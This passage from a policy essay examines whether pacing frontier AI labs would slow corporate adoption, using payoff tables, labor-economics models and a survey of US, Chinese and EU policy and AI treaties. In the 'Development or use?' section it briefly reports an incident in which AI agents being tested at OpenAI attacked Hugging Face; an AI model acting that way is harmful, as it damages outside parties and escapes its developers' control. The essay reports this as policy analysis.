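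The stock of AI capabilities that companies have yet to adopt would also be larger by the time a serious slowdown began. The AI Futures Project is confident about aggressive pacing only from around when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. A company that has barely started using today's coding agents would then have a great deal of catching up to do, even if no lab released another model.

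Many customers already choose models well behind the best. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, offers some evidence. American models handled around 70% of its tokens a year ago and now handle closer to 30%, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Price is a likely reason. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models have more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, and lists American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb for customer service and the delivery company DoorDash.

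OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, though. Developers go there to compare models and prices, and a bank that buys Claude through Amazon doesn't show up in its numbers. Counting tokens also gives a million words of cheap text sorting the same weight as a million words of difficult programming, and American labs still dominate the expensive end of the market. Still, the figures do establish that a lot of paid work gets done without the best model, and that work would go on through a pause.

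### How closely do open-weight models follow?

If open-weight models stay close to the frontier, a company that can't get a newer closed model may find an open one that is nearly as good.

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by counting how long ago the leading models first reached the test scores that the trailing models reach today. On dozens of tests, China's best models now do about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch counts from public release, but American labs often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, so the ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to estimate the true gap between the labs. The public gap is more relevant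 to adoption, because customers can't buy unreleased models.

Both estimates are for Chinese models, but they are a fair guide to open-weight models too, because most of China's AI companies publish the weights of their best models. The lag varies by skill, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding. Test scores may also understate the lag in messy work that no benchmark covers.

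A lag of about seven months is no obstacle for a company that runs year-old models, because an open-weight model that scores better than the one it uses is probably already available.

It's less clear that open-weight models would keep improving if the American labs slowed down. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Chinese labs gain a lot from following close behind the American ones. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in September that a campaign by Alibaba had drawn 151 million exchanges from Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Chinese labs also buy training data later and more cheaply, and copy techniques that others have shown to work.

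The Institute for Progress tried to estimate the size of this advantage. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. The institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, though it had little evidence to calibrate this on. ChinaTalk therefore expects that a slower American frontier would slow the followers as well. If the American labs held back each model for an extra six months, the Chinese labs would have six fewer months of fresh models to learn from.

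Open-weight models would reduce the effect of a frontier slowdown on adopters, but not eliminate it. They would probably keep improving for about a year, the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American frontier labs halted. After that, Chinese labs would have to make their own discoveries with far less compute. They have already made some impressive ones, particularly in efficiency, so a complete stall seems unlikely.

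Governments may also restrict open-weight models for reasons unrelated to pacing. According to MacCarthy, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, and American authorities are moving towards blocking companies from using Chinese models. Either policy could slow adoption by American businesses more than a pause at the frontier would, at least in the short run, because it would disrupt tools they use today.

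### What a slower frontier would hold back

The argument that slowing the frontier labs would slow adoption elsewhere starts from tasks that AI can't yet do reliably enough. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps in a row right to settle a disputed payment. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it settles about 67% of disputes correctly (0.98^20). A newer model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time settles about 90% correctly. A payments company that needs nine correct results in ten could use only the newer model. A small gain in reliability can make a use practical all at once, so delaying the gain would delay adoption.

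Something like this may have happened in programming. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written code spread quickly once a stronger model came out.

Lifland has roughly estimated how long pacing would delay the most ambitious uses of AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because slower AI research delays everything that depends on it. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

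Anthropic's voluntary measures would do less. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and if it kept this throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later. Its six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they concern when a lab has an AI that could do the work. A company such as an insurer with 40-year-old software would take longer to start using it for that work.

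Falling costs could also drive adoption, and slowing the frontier labs would only partly slow that decline. Some savings come from new models that match older ones at a lower price, and those would arrive later or not at all. Others come from engineers finding cheaper ways to run the same model, and the AI Futures Project expects such improvements to continue even under a full pause.

Customers would feel a delay in releases much sooner than a limit on research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, in endorsing Amodei's call, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. ChinaTalk suggests American regulation may be heading that way, with longer safety tests before release, but doesn't count this as pacing because capabilities would grow as fast as before.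 Delaying releases would slow adoption at companies that want the newest model while the labs kept pulling ahead privately, which Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had worried about in July.

### A six-month delay for a firm that is a year behind

Suppose an agreement delays a lab's release of a new model from January 2028 to July. The Irish payments company usually puts a model on its live systems a year after release, so without the agreement it would have started using this one in January 2029. Whether the agreement changes that date depends on how the company spends the year.

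Some of the work can begin only when the model is out. The company has to test it on its own data and wait for other customers to find the faults. The rest, such as replacing old software, training staff and finding the money, can go ahead without the model. The company adopts when both parts are finished:

adoption date = the later of (release date + testing time) and (date when the company is otherwise ready)

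If the company will be otherwise ready in January 2029 whatever the lab does, the result depends only on the testing time.

| Testing time | Testing ends, without the delay | Testing ends, with the delay | Adoption, with the delay | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2028 | October 2028 | January 2029 | None |
| 6 months | July 2028 | January 2029 | January 2029 | None |
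| 9 months | October 2028 | April 2029 | April 2029 | 3 months |
| 12 months | January 2029 | July 2029 | July 2029 | 6 months |

A six-month delay has no effect if testing takes six months or less, because the company's own preparations take longer. Each month of testing beyond six adds a month to the effect. Even in the last row, the delay doesn't change what the company runs before January 2029, a year after the lab's original date.

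The upper rows probably describe more companies than the lower rows, because reorganising work was the slowest part of adoption in the surveys, and companies can do it without the latest model. The lower rows fit a bank or hospital whose regulator requires a long trial of each new version.

The table does not cover some companies. One that has finished its preparations and is waiting for a model reliable enough to work on its ledger isn't a year behind, so it loses the full six months straight away. Another may lack only the money. If the labs cut prices during a pause to keep their chips in use, that company would adopt sooner than it would have without any agreement.

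A lasting slowdown would eventually affect almost everyone. Say a lab that used to release a model every six months now takes nine. The next model is three months late, and the one after it six. The company with three months of testing has nine months to spare, so the delays to the first three models don't affect it. The fourth comes out a year late, about three years after the slowdown began, and the company gets it three months later than it otherwise would have. This assumes the company keeps preparing on the old schedule, but in practice it might slow down once the labs did.

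### Development or use?

Those who want to restrict development can accept all of this. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has the same purpose. The danger that worries them most can arise inside a lab before any customer adopts the technology. The OpenAI incident supports their case, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and limits on customers' use of AI would not have stopped them. There are also only a handful of frontier labs to watch, compared with millions of adopters. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. On that view, letting companies keep their chatbots and coding agents is a small concession that makes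 a long pause bearable.

Amodei agrees about the danger but believes that labs can build AI safely if they go slowly enough, and that the benefits are too great to give up. In the CBS interview he rejected a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence on penalty of up to 20 years in prison, arguing that a ban would also rule out medical breakthroughs. The disagreement is about how much to restrict development, and neither position would restrict the payments company's agents.

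People who are more concerned with how AI is used have different harms in mind. Amodei himself lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, and models already on sale can cause some of it. They can also power an agent that deletes the wrong payment records. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most effects depend on how organisations use AI, a pause at the labs would leave those effects in place for years, and a rule that pushed the labs' compute towards customers could make some of them happen sooner. A government worried mainly about employment would get very little from a frontier agreement in its first year or two, and might regret the side effects. But rules on use would do very little about a lab losing control of an unreleased model, which may be impossible to undo.

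During an international pause, revenue from adoption would fund a growing number of chips used only to serve customers. The AI Futures Project calls compute that isn't advancing capabilities "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, labs could turn all of it to training at once, and progress could be faster than if nobody had paused. Because of this risk, the group's international plan includes mutually assured compute destruction. So even someone who cares only about superintelligence has a reason to ask how fast adoption grows during a pause, and who could switch those chips to training.

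## When would slower adoption need an agreement between countries?

A government that wants to slow adoption can pass its own law, and for many harms that is enough. The usual argument for an international agreement is that competition prevents anyone from slowing down alone. Tavis meant this when she called the employers' position a prisoner's dilemma. That term has an exact meaning, and it fits fewer situations than people use it for.

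### Two firms and four outcomes

Suppose the Irish payments company and its rival in Singapore each decide whether to let AI agents work on their live systems. The table gives their yearly profits in millions, with the Irish company's profit listed first.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Irish company waits** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Irish company adopts** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the rival waits, the Irish company earns 12 million a year by adopting and 10 million by waiting. If the rival adopts, it earns 8 million by adopting and 5 million by waiting. Adopting earns it more in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both adopt and earn 8 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had waited. This could happen if the agents mostly help each firm take customers from the other, while both pay for the software and its mistakes. A promise to wait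 would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. An enforced rule that made both wait would be worth 2 million a year to each firm.

If we change one number, so that each firm earns 13 million when both adopt, each still earns more by adopting, whether the other waits (12 against 10) or adopts (13 against 5). But each now ends up 3 million better off than if both had waited, so a rule that held them back would only cost them money.

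An outsider would have trouble telling these two situations apart, because in both of them firms rush to adopt and managers can truthfully say that waiting would hurt their firms. So the rush is not evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of one would have to show what profits would have been if every firm had waited, which nobody can observe.

In a milder case, both firms again earn 8 if both adopt, but a firm that adopts alone earns only 9, perhaps because its errors look worse next to a careful rival. Each firm would then wait if it expected the other to wait. The firms would need reassurance that they would both wait, which an industry standard might provide, but they would not need penalties for adopting.

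Profits also leave out the effects on customers and workers. If both firms adopt and pass their savings on in lower prices, their profits may fall to 8 while their customers gain far more than the firms lose. Price cartels also let firms escape a prisoner's dilemma, and governments rightly ban them. Conversely, both firms could earn profits of 13 while the staff who used to do the work lose out. A government has to consider firms, customers and workers before it decides that adoption is too fast.

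### Why adoption might be too fast

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) comes closest to showing that employers face a real dilemma. It argues that a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but because workers are also customers, the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry.

One of their numerical examples has seven identical firms. A worker's wage is 1 and AI does the same work for 0.30, so a firm saves 0.70 for each worker it replaces. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. The industry therefore loses 0.35 in sales for each replaced worker (half of the 0.70 in lost income), and the firm that replaced the worker bears a seventh of that, or 0.05. Each further task is harder to automate than the one before, so each firm stops after automating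 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 35%.

The owners also lose when each firm decides for itself. Automation then raises profit by less than 2% of the original wage bill, compared with about 6% at the joint optimum. Profit is still slightly higher than it would be without automation, so the firms in this example have a reason to want less automation, but not to eliminate it.

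But if AI cost only a little more, this would become a strict dilemma, in which every firm would prefer that nobody had automated. At 0.40 per task, each firm would automate 55% of its tasks and earn less than if nobody had automated, by a little over 1% of the original wage bill. If handing over tasks cost nothing, though, full automation would hurt the firms only when the saving per worker was smaller than the lost sales. At a price of 0.30, the saving is twice as large as the lost sales. The seven firms would then be in the version of the game where both players earn 13, although their workers might be much worse off.

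More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage, while a monopolist would bear all of it. The result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Firms then automate too little, because each creates customers for its rivals without being paid for it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is less likely, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

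Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test several remedies. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the excess automation. A basic income and a tax on profits leave the rate of automation unchanged, since neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A voluntary pact restrains only the firms that join. If four of the seven firms made one, they would cut their automation rate to 50% while the other three stayed at 65%. In the model, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess, and they warn that a country that imposed one alone could push the automation abroad.

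The model leaves out the central bank, though. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same loss of demand when income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. If policy does not react, the economy can fall into a slump with rising productivity and high unemployment. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. But early on, real wages have to fall to keep people in work, which tends to happen through inflation, and later the bank may be unable to cut rates far enough because they can't go much below zero. Fornaro and Wolf would therefore add employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour. If they are right, a country that fears lost demand has better tools than a slower rollout, and can use all of them without other countries' agreement.

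Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason for slower automation, one that does not depend on rivalry between firms. Displaced workers need years to move into another occupation, and meanwhile they can't borrow against their future wages. Losing a euro during those years therefore hurts them more than losing one afterwards. Firms do not take this into account, so they automate earlier than even a government that does not care about inequality would want.

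In a model fitted to the US economy, automation would get halfway to its final level in 16 years if left alone, and the best policy would stretch this to 22. A tax on automation would achieve this, starting at about 5%, rising to 7% over a decade and falling to almost nothing by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, leaving a gain of 0.20% for society as a whole. Both the gain and the delay are modest. The estimates are based on how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980, and AI may displace workers faster than automation has over that period. A government that could give displaced workers enough money when they needed it would have no reason to slow automation, but matching the tax's benefit to them would cost about $20,000 per worker.

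### Waiting to learn

Adoption can also be too fast because nobody knows yet how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as cyberattacks that disrupt production or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so a sector that waits chooses with better information.

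They illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it, and the damage in each of those is between one and five times its output. If nothing goes wrong, the estimated chance of disaster should fall to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the model's formula, only about 3% of sectors switch in the first 20 years, and nearly 80% within 40.

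If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay now loses little of the total. This result holds only where the possible damage is larger than the benefit. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

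The forty-year figure assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so there is nothing to gain from switching early. It should not be read as a forecast for AI. If the new technology starts out 65% better, then under the same formula about 17% of sectors switch immediately and all of them switch within about 27 years. That is still slow, but it shows how much the delay depends on the starting point.

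The model's other weakness is its assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That is sometimes realistic, but the failures of Epic's sepsis tool came to light only once hospitals used it. If faults appear only in use, banning the technology also stops society from learning about them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors could then be worthwhile as an experiment.

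Without regulation, firms in this model adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be terrible for a democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the sector that should wait longest could be among the first to switch. Taxes that differ by sector can change the order, which a uniform tax on use can't. So can a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

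### What delay costs

Any delay also gives up the benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime. If agents on its ledger would save the Irish payments company €10 million a year, but with some chance of causing an irreversible €500 million loss, waiting a year costs €10 million. The wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the loss by more than two percentage points, because 2% of €500 million is €10 million. A wait during which nobody tests anything probably wouldn't reduce it that much.

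If the company knew it would have to pay for the €500 million loss, it could do this calculation itself, with better information than a regulator has. The economist Joshua Gans makes roughly this objection, finding that in many situations making firms liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Liability works badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets, when the victims live in another country and would have to sue in a foreign court, or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular agent. In ordinary commerce, though, Gans has a good point, and a government that wants a delay should be able to say what it expects to learn in the meantime.

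### Is the harm to workers happening?

The arguments about jobs hold only if many people lose income faster than they can find other work. Some employers say this has begun. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But executives have a motive to credit AI for layoffs, because it sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people.

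If AI is replacing workers, young people should be among the first affected, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no visible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

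The American and French results are consistent with an early effect of AI on beginners. The Canadian result shows that something else, such as a generally weak job market, can produce much the same pattern. Exposure also measures what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers use it for. Based on these studies together, it is fairly likely that AI has done some harm to young workers in exposed jobs, but unlikely that it has caused widespread displacement so far.

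This is far less displacement than the layoff model requires. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which their effect would show, and they call the effect a vulnerability rather than a present crisis. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of it, because a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Beraja and Zorzi's argument requires less, since it applies to anyone who loses an occupation and can't borrow. But a 23-year-old who never got a first job has no lost wage to insure, so the help that suits displaced clerks may miss the group with the clearest evidence of harm.

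### Which harms need other countries?

Each of these models covers only one country, so even where they justify slower adoption, they can't show that it requires a treaty. A separate test of whether a treaty is needed is whether a country's own law would protect its people even if every other country did nothing.

A country can prevent many harms by slowing adoption on its own, without an agreement. If an AI tool misses sepsis in Irish hospitals, Ireland can require trials before hospitals use it, and its patients are safer whatever Singapore does. The same goes for software that wrongly refuses people a loan or a benefit. A cautious country can also learn from what happens in countries that adopt first.

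Countries can mostly deal with lost jobs on their own too, since they set their own unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes. Interest rates are a partial exception for Ireland, because the European Central Bank sets them for the whole euro area. Some of the damage spreads abroad, since people who lose their wages buy fewer imports, and a small country that exports most of its output depends more on foreign customers than on its own workers' spending. But it's hard to imagine governments negotiating over each other's layoffs for that reason alone.

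Other harms cross borders directly. Suppose a bank abroad lets agents send payment orders without checks, and a fault sends thousands of wrong orders into a network that Irish banks share. A strict Irish law on Irish companies would not prevent this. Cyberattacks pose the same problem, because the victim's government usually has no power over the attacker. A country can still partly protect itself, for instance by making its banks check incoming orders. Such defences may be a better use of effort than a treaty if they are cheap, but if they are expensive or unreliable, the country needs other countries to act.

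Fear of losing trade is a different problem. The Irish law does protect Irish customers from the agents' mistakes, but it also makes the Irish company slower or more expensive, so business moves to Singapore. If enough business moves, Ireland loses jobs and tax revenue, and the world still has just as many unsupervised agents as before. The two governments are then in the same position as the firms in the two-firm table, where each would accept a strict rule if the other did but neither wants to go first.

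Governments should check whether this fear is justified before they act on it. Firms that wait lose business only if adoption makes their rivals noticeably better, and most of McKinsey's respondents had yet to see AI contribute to earnings. The loss also depends on how the government writes the rule. If it covers every company that serves customers in Europe, wherever the company is based, the Singapore firm gains an advantage only outside Europe.

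The other government also has to want the bargain. If Singapore expects to earn 13 when everyone adopts, it has no reason to accept a rule that leaves it with 10. It may value the benefits more. A country with too few doctors might reasonably accept an AI tool with an error rate that a richer country would refuse, and calling it a free rider would be wrong. So an agreement makes sense for harms that cross borders, or where fear of losing trade stops countries from passing rules they all want. Even then, only the countries that share the payment network or compete in the market need to join.

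### Why four countries join and the fifth stays out

Countries that would all gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one, because no court can force them to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) asks which agreements can survive without such enforcement, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the answer in a form that needs only arithmetic.

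In a simple example, ten identical countries share a payment network, and each can require a person to approve anything an agent does to live payment systems. A country that requires this loses 1 unit, but it makes the network safer, which gives every country, including itself, 0.3 units. A country that acted alone would be 0.7 units worse off, so it doesn't act. If all ten act, each gains 3 units and loses 1, which leaves it 2 units better off.

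Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and do so only if it leaves them better off than doing nothing. If *k* members restrain themselves, each gets 0.3*k* − 1, which is positive when there are at least four. Outsiders get the full 0.3*k* because they don't restrain themselves.

| Members restraining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Result |
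|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | The members give up, and everyone gets 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Nobody wants to join or leave |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A member can leave and get 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | A member can leave and get 2.7 |

An agreement among four countries is stable because it would collapse if any member left. The other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. If one of five members leaves, the remaining four still gain from restraint and continue, so the country that left benefits without restraining itself. A sixth, seventh or tenth member would have no reason to stay either. With four members and six outsiders, the ten countries gain 8 in total, compared with 20 if all ten had joined.

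The members can't credibly threaten to abandon the agreement if even one country leaves. The threat would keep all ten in if everyone believed it, but the nine remaining members would still get 1.7 each by carrying on, so when the time came they would meet and agree to do so. Barrett stresses this because diplomats can always renegotiate. The limit of four also holds when the countries face the same choice every year and can punish a cheat by suspending their own restraint for a year. In a group of four, each of the others gets 0.3 during the punishment year and would get 0.2 by forgiving, so they punish. In a group of five, each would get 0.5 by forgiving, so they forgive.

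In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 1 divided by 0.3. Agreements therefore tend to attract more members when full cooperation is worth less. If each country's restraint gave everyone 0.6, full cooperation would be worth 50 in total, but only two countries would join. If it gave everyone 0.15, seven would join, but full cooperation would be worth only 5. Barrett also concludes that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply, because a penalty strong enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating.

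Trade restrictions can make joining worthwhile. A country that joins an existing group of four or more loses 1 and gains 0.3, a net loss of 0.7, so it would join if staying out meant losing more than that in trade. If each member's restrictions made every outsider lose 0.1, an outsider would lose 0.4 with four members and stay out, but with eight members it would lose 0.8, so the last two countries would join and nobody would want to leave. The countries would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to join if enough others did, and the difficulty would be getting from four members to eight. *Earth stewardship* describes this change in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, where the threat of trade restrictions on outsiders helped bring countries in. It also mentions William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate agreement whose members would give each other trade benefits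 that outsiders could not get.

Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that the members will impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack both credibility and legitimacy. The problem could be serious with AI, because a small group of members might have to cut itself off from a large country's software and financial services.

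Members can also pay outsiders to join. When a fifth country joins, it loses 0.7, but the four existing members gain 0.3 each, or 1.2 together. If each member pays the newcomer 0.2, the newcomer ends up with 1.3 instead of 1.2, and each member ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.2. Everyone is better off, but each of the four would rather leave and let the others pay. Payments therefore work best when some countries gain so much more from restraint than others that they would stay in regardless.

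The real world differs from these assumptions in ways that could make a partial agreement work better or worse than the model implies. Countries are not identical, and if most of the risk came from three or four large economies, an agreement among them could achieve a lot. On the other hand, the model assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount of safety. If attackers can work from any country that lets them, restraint by nine countries out of ten may add little safety.

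### Two rival states

Writers on AI governance call a version with much higher stakes the "rival AI deployment problem". In this version, a state sees strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within about two years, and it fears for its own security or system of government. It can accept this and hope for the best. It can threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes, which might delay the deployment but might also start a war. Or the two can agree beforehand on what tests the system must pass and what its owner may use it for.

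This is very different from the Irish company's decision about its ledger, and a treaty on one would not settle the other. The state version is easier in one respect because it has few players. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, because if either leaves, the other stops cooperating too, so neither can benefit from the other's restraint without holding back itself. But the model assumes that each country can see what the other does, which is hard when the work happens inside a data centre.

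## Do governments want slower adoption, and what have they agreed?

China, the United States and the European Union all have official plans to speed up AI adoption by companies and public bodies. Many governments worry about the most capable models, and some have signed declarations about them, but those declarations barely address the pace of adoption.

China has the most explicit adoption targets. In the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, its State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas that include industry, consumer goods and public services. The target counts devices such as phones and cars along with agents, so China could meet it without handing much work to agents. The target still matters for any negotiation. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, observes that Washington judges leadership in AI by computing power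 and the performance of its best models, while Beijing judges it by how deeply AI has spread through the economy and public services. If that's right, a limit on adoption would hinder China's goals more than a limit on training would.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House set no percentages, but it complained that large, established organisations were adopting AI too slowly and told federal agencies to give frontier models to every employee whose work could benefit. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe federal policy since then as "adoption-first". Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but the order rules out any mandatory licence. A national security memorandum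 three days later made adoption one of its four pillars and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directed about €1 billion to AI adoption in sectors such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. The EU wants 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030. In 2025, 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

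These plans differ in how much money and pressure are behind them, and their targets may not be met. But slowing adoption as a goal in itself would require all three to reverse a published policy.

### Why poorer countries ask for more

Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN's scientific panel on AI, report that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups that responded ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and public services) first.

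Most developing countries have no frontier lab and depend on the United States or China for the technology. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that many of them therefore put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that these countries tend to treat AI governance as part of a larger development agenda. With 2.2 billion people still offline, a government may reasonably think that AI adoption is too slow.

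A global limit could also keep poorer countries behind. If every country froze adoption at today's level, a country where 5% of firms use AI would stay behind one where 40% do, even though the second probably causes more of the risk. A fairer limit would have to let poorer countries catch up, so it would slow total adoption less.

China has noticed poorer countries' demand for AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. A coalition that asked poorer countries to slow adoption would have to compete with China's offer. These countries may still support rules. Kenya and South Africa signed the September declaration on controlling frontier models, which includes a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to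 the benefits of AI".

### Public worry and official replies

The public is more cautious than its governments. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that year how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

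Neither poll asked whether companies should adopt AI more slowly. People who want safety rules may still use a chatbot at work, and unease about AI may not translate into support for government action. American voters have been clearer about data centres. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties showed they opposed unrestricted construction, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That could slow adoption indirectly, because running models for customers requires data centres, as well as training them. Trump advised communities to make the companies pay but not to shut them out.

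Several rival chief executives backed Amodei when he called for slower frontier AI development in September 2026, but Trump did not. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Xi Jinping sounded more accommodating when he visited Washington two weeks after Amodei's call. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not propose slowing it down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

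By November Trump had hardened his public position. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though he admitted that it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term.) Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, but she was talking about the labs, not the banks and hospitals that buy from them.

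### What the agreements require

Governments have still reached agreements on AI. The table lists the main ones, along with the EU's own law, which has effects outside the EU.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom? | Does it touch the speed of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Yes, once in force | States that ratify it | Each state must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium |
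| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, 2025 | No | Nobody | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | Nobody | Only if tests before release cause delays |
| US-China understandings, September and November 2026 | No | The two governments, politically | Only in major military operations |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Providers and deployers whose AI affects people in the EU | It bans a few uses and sets conditions on others |

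The Framework Convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Its 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports that Japan, Canada, Israel and the United States have signed. However, signing alone doesn't oblige a state to carry out the treaty.

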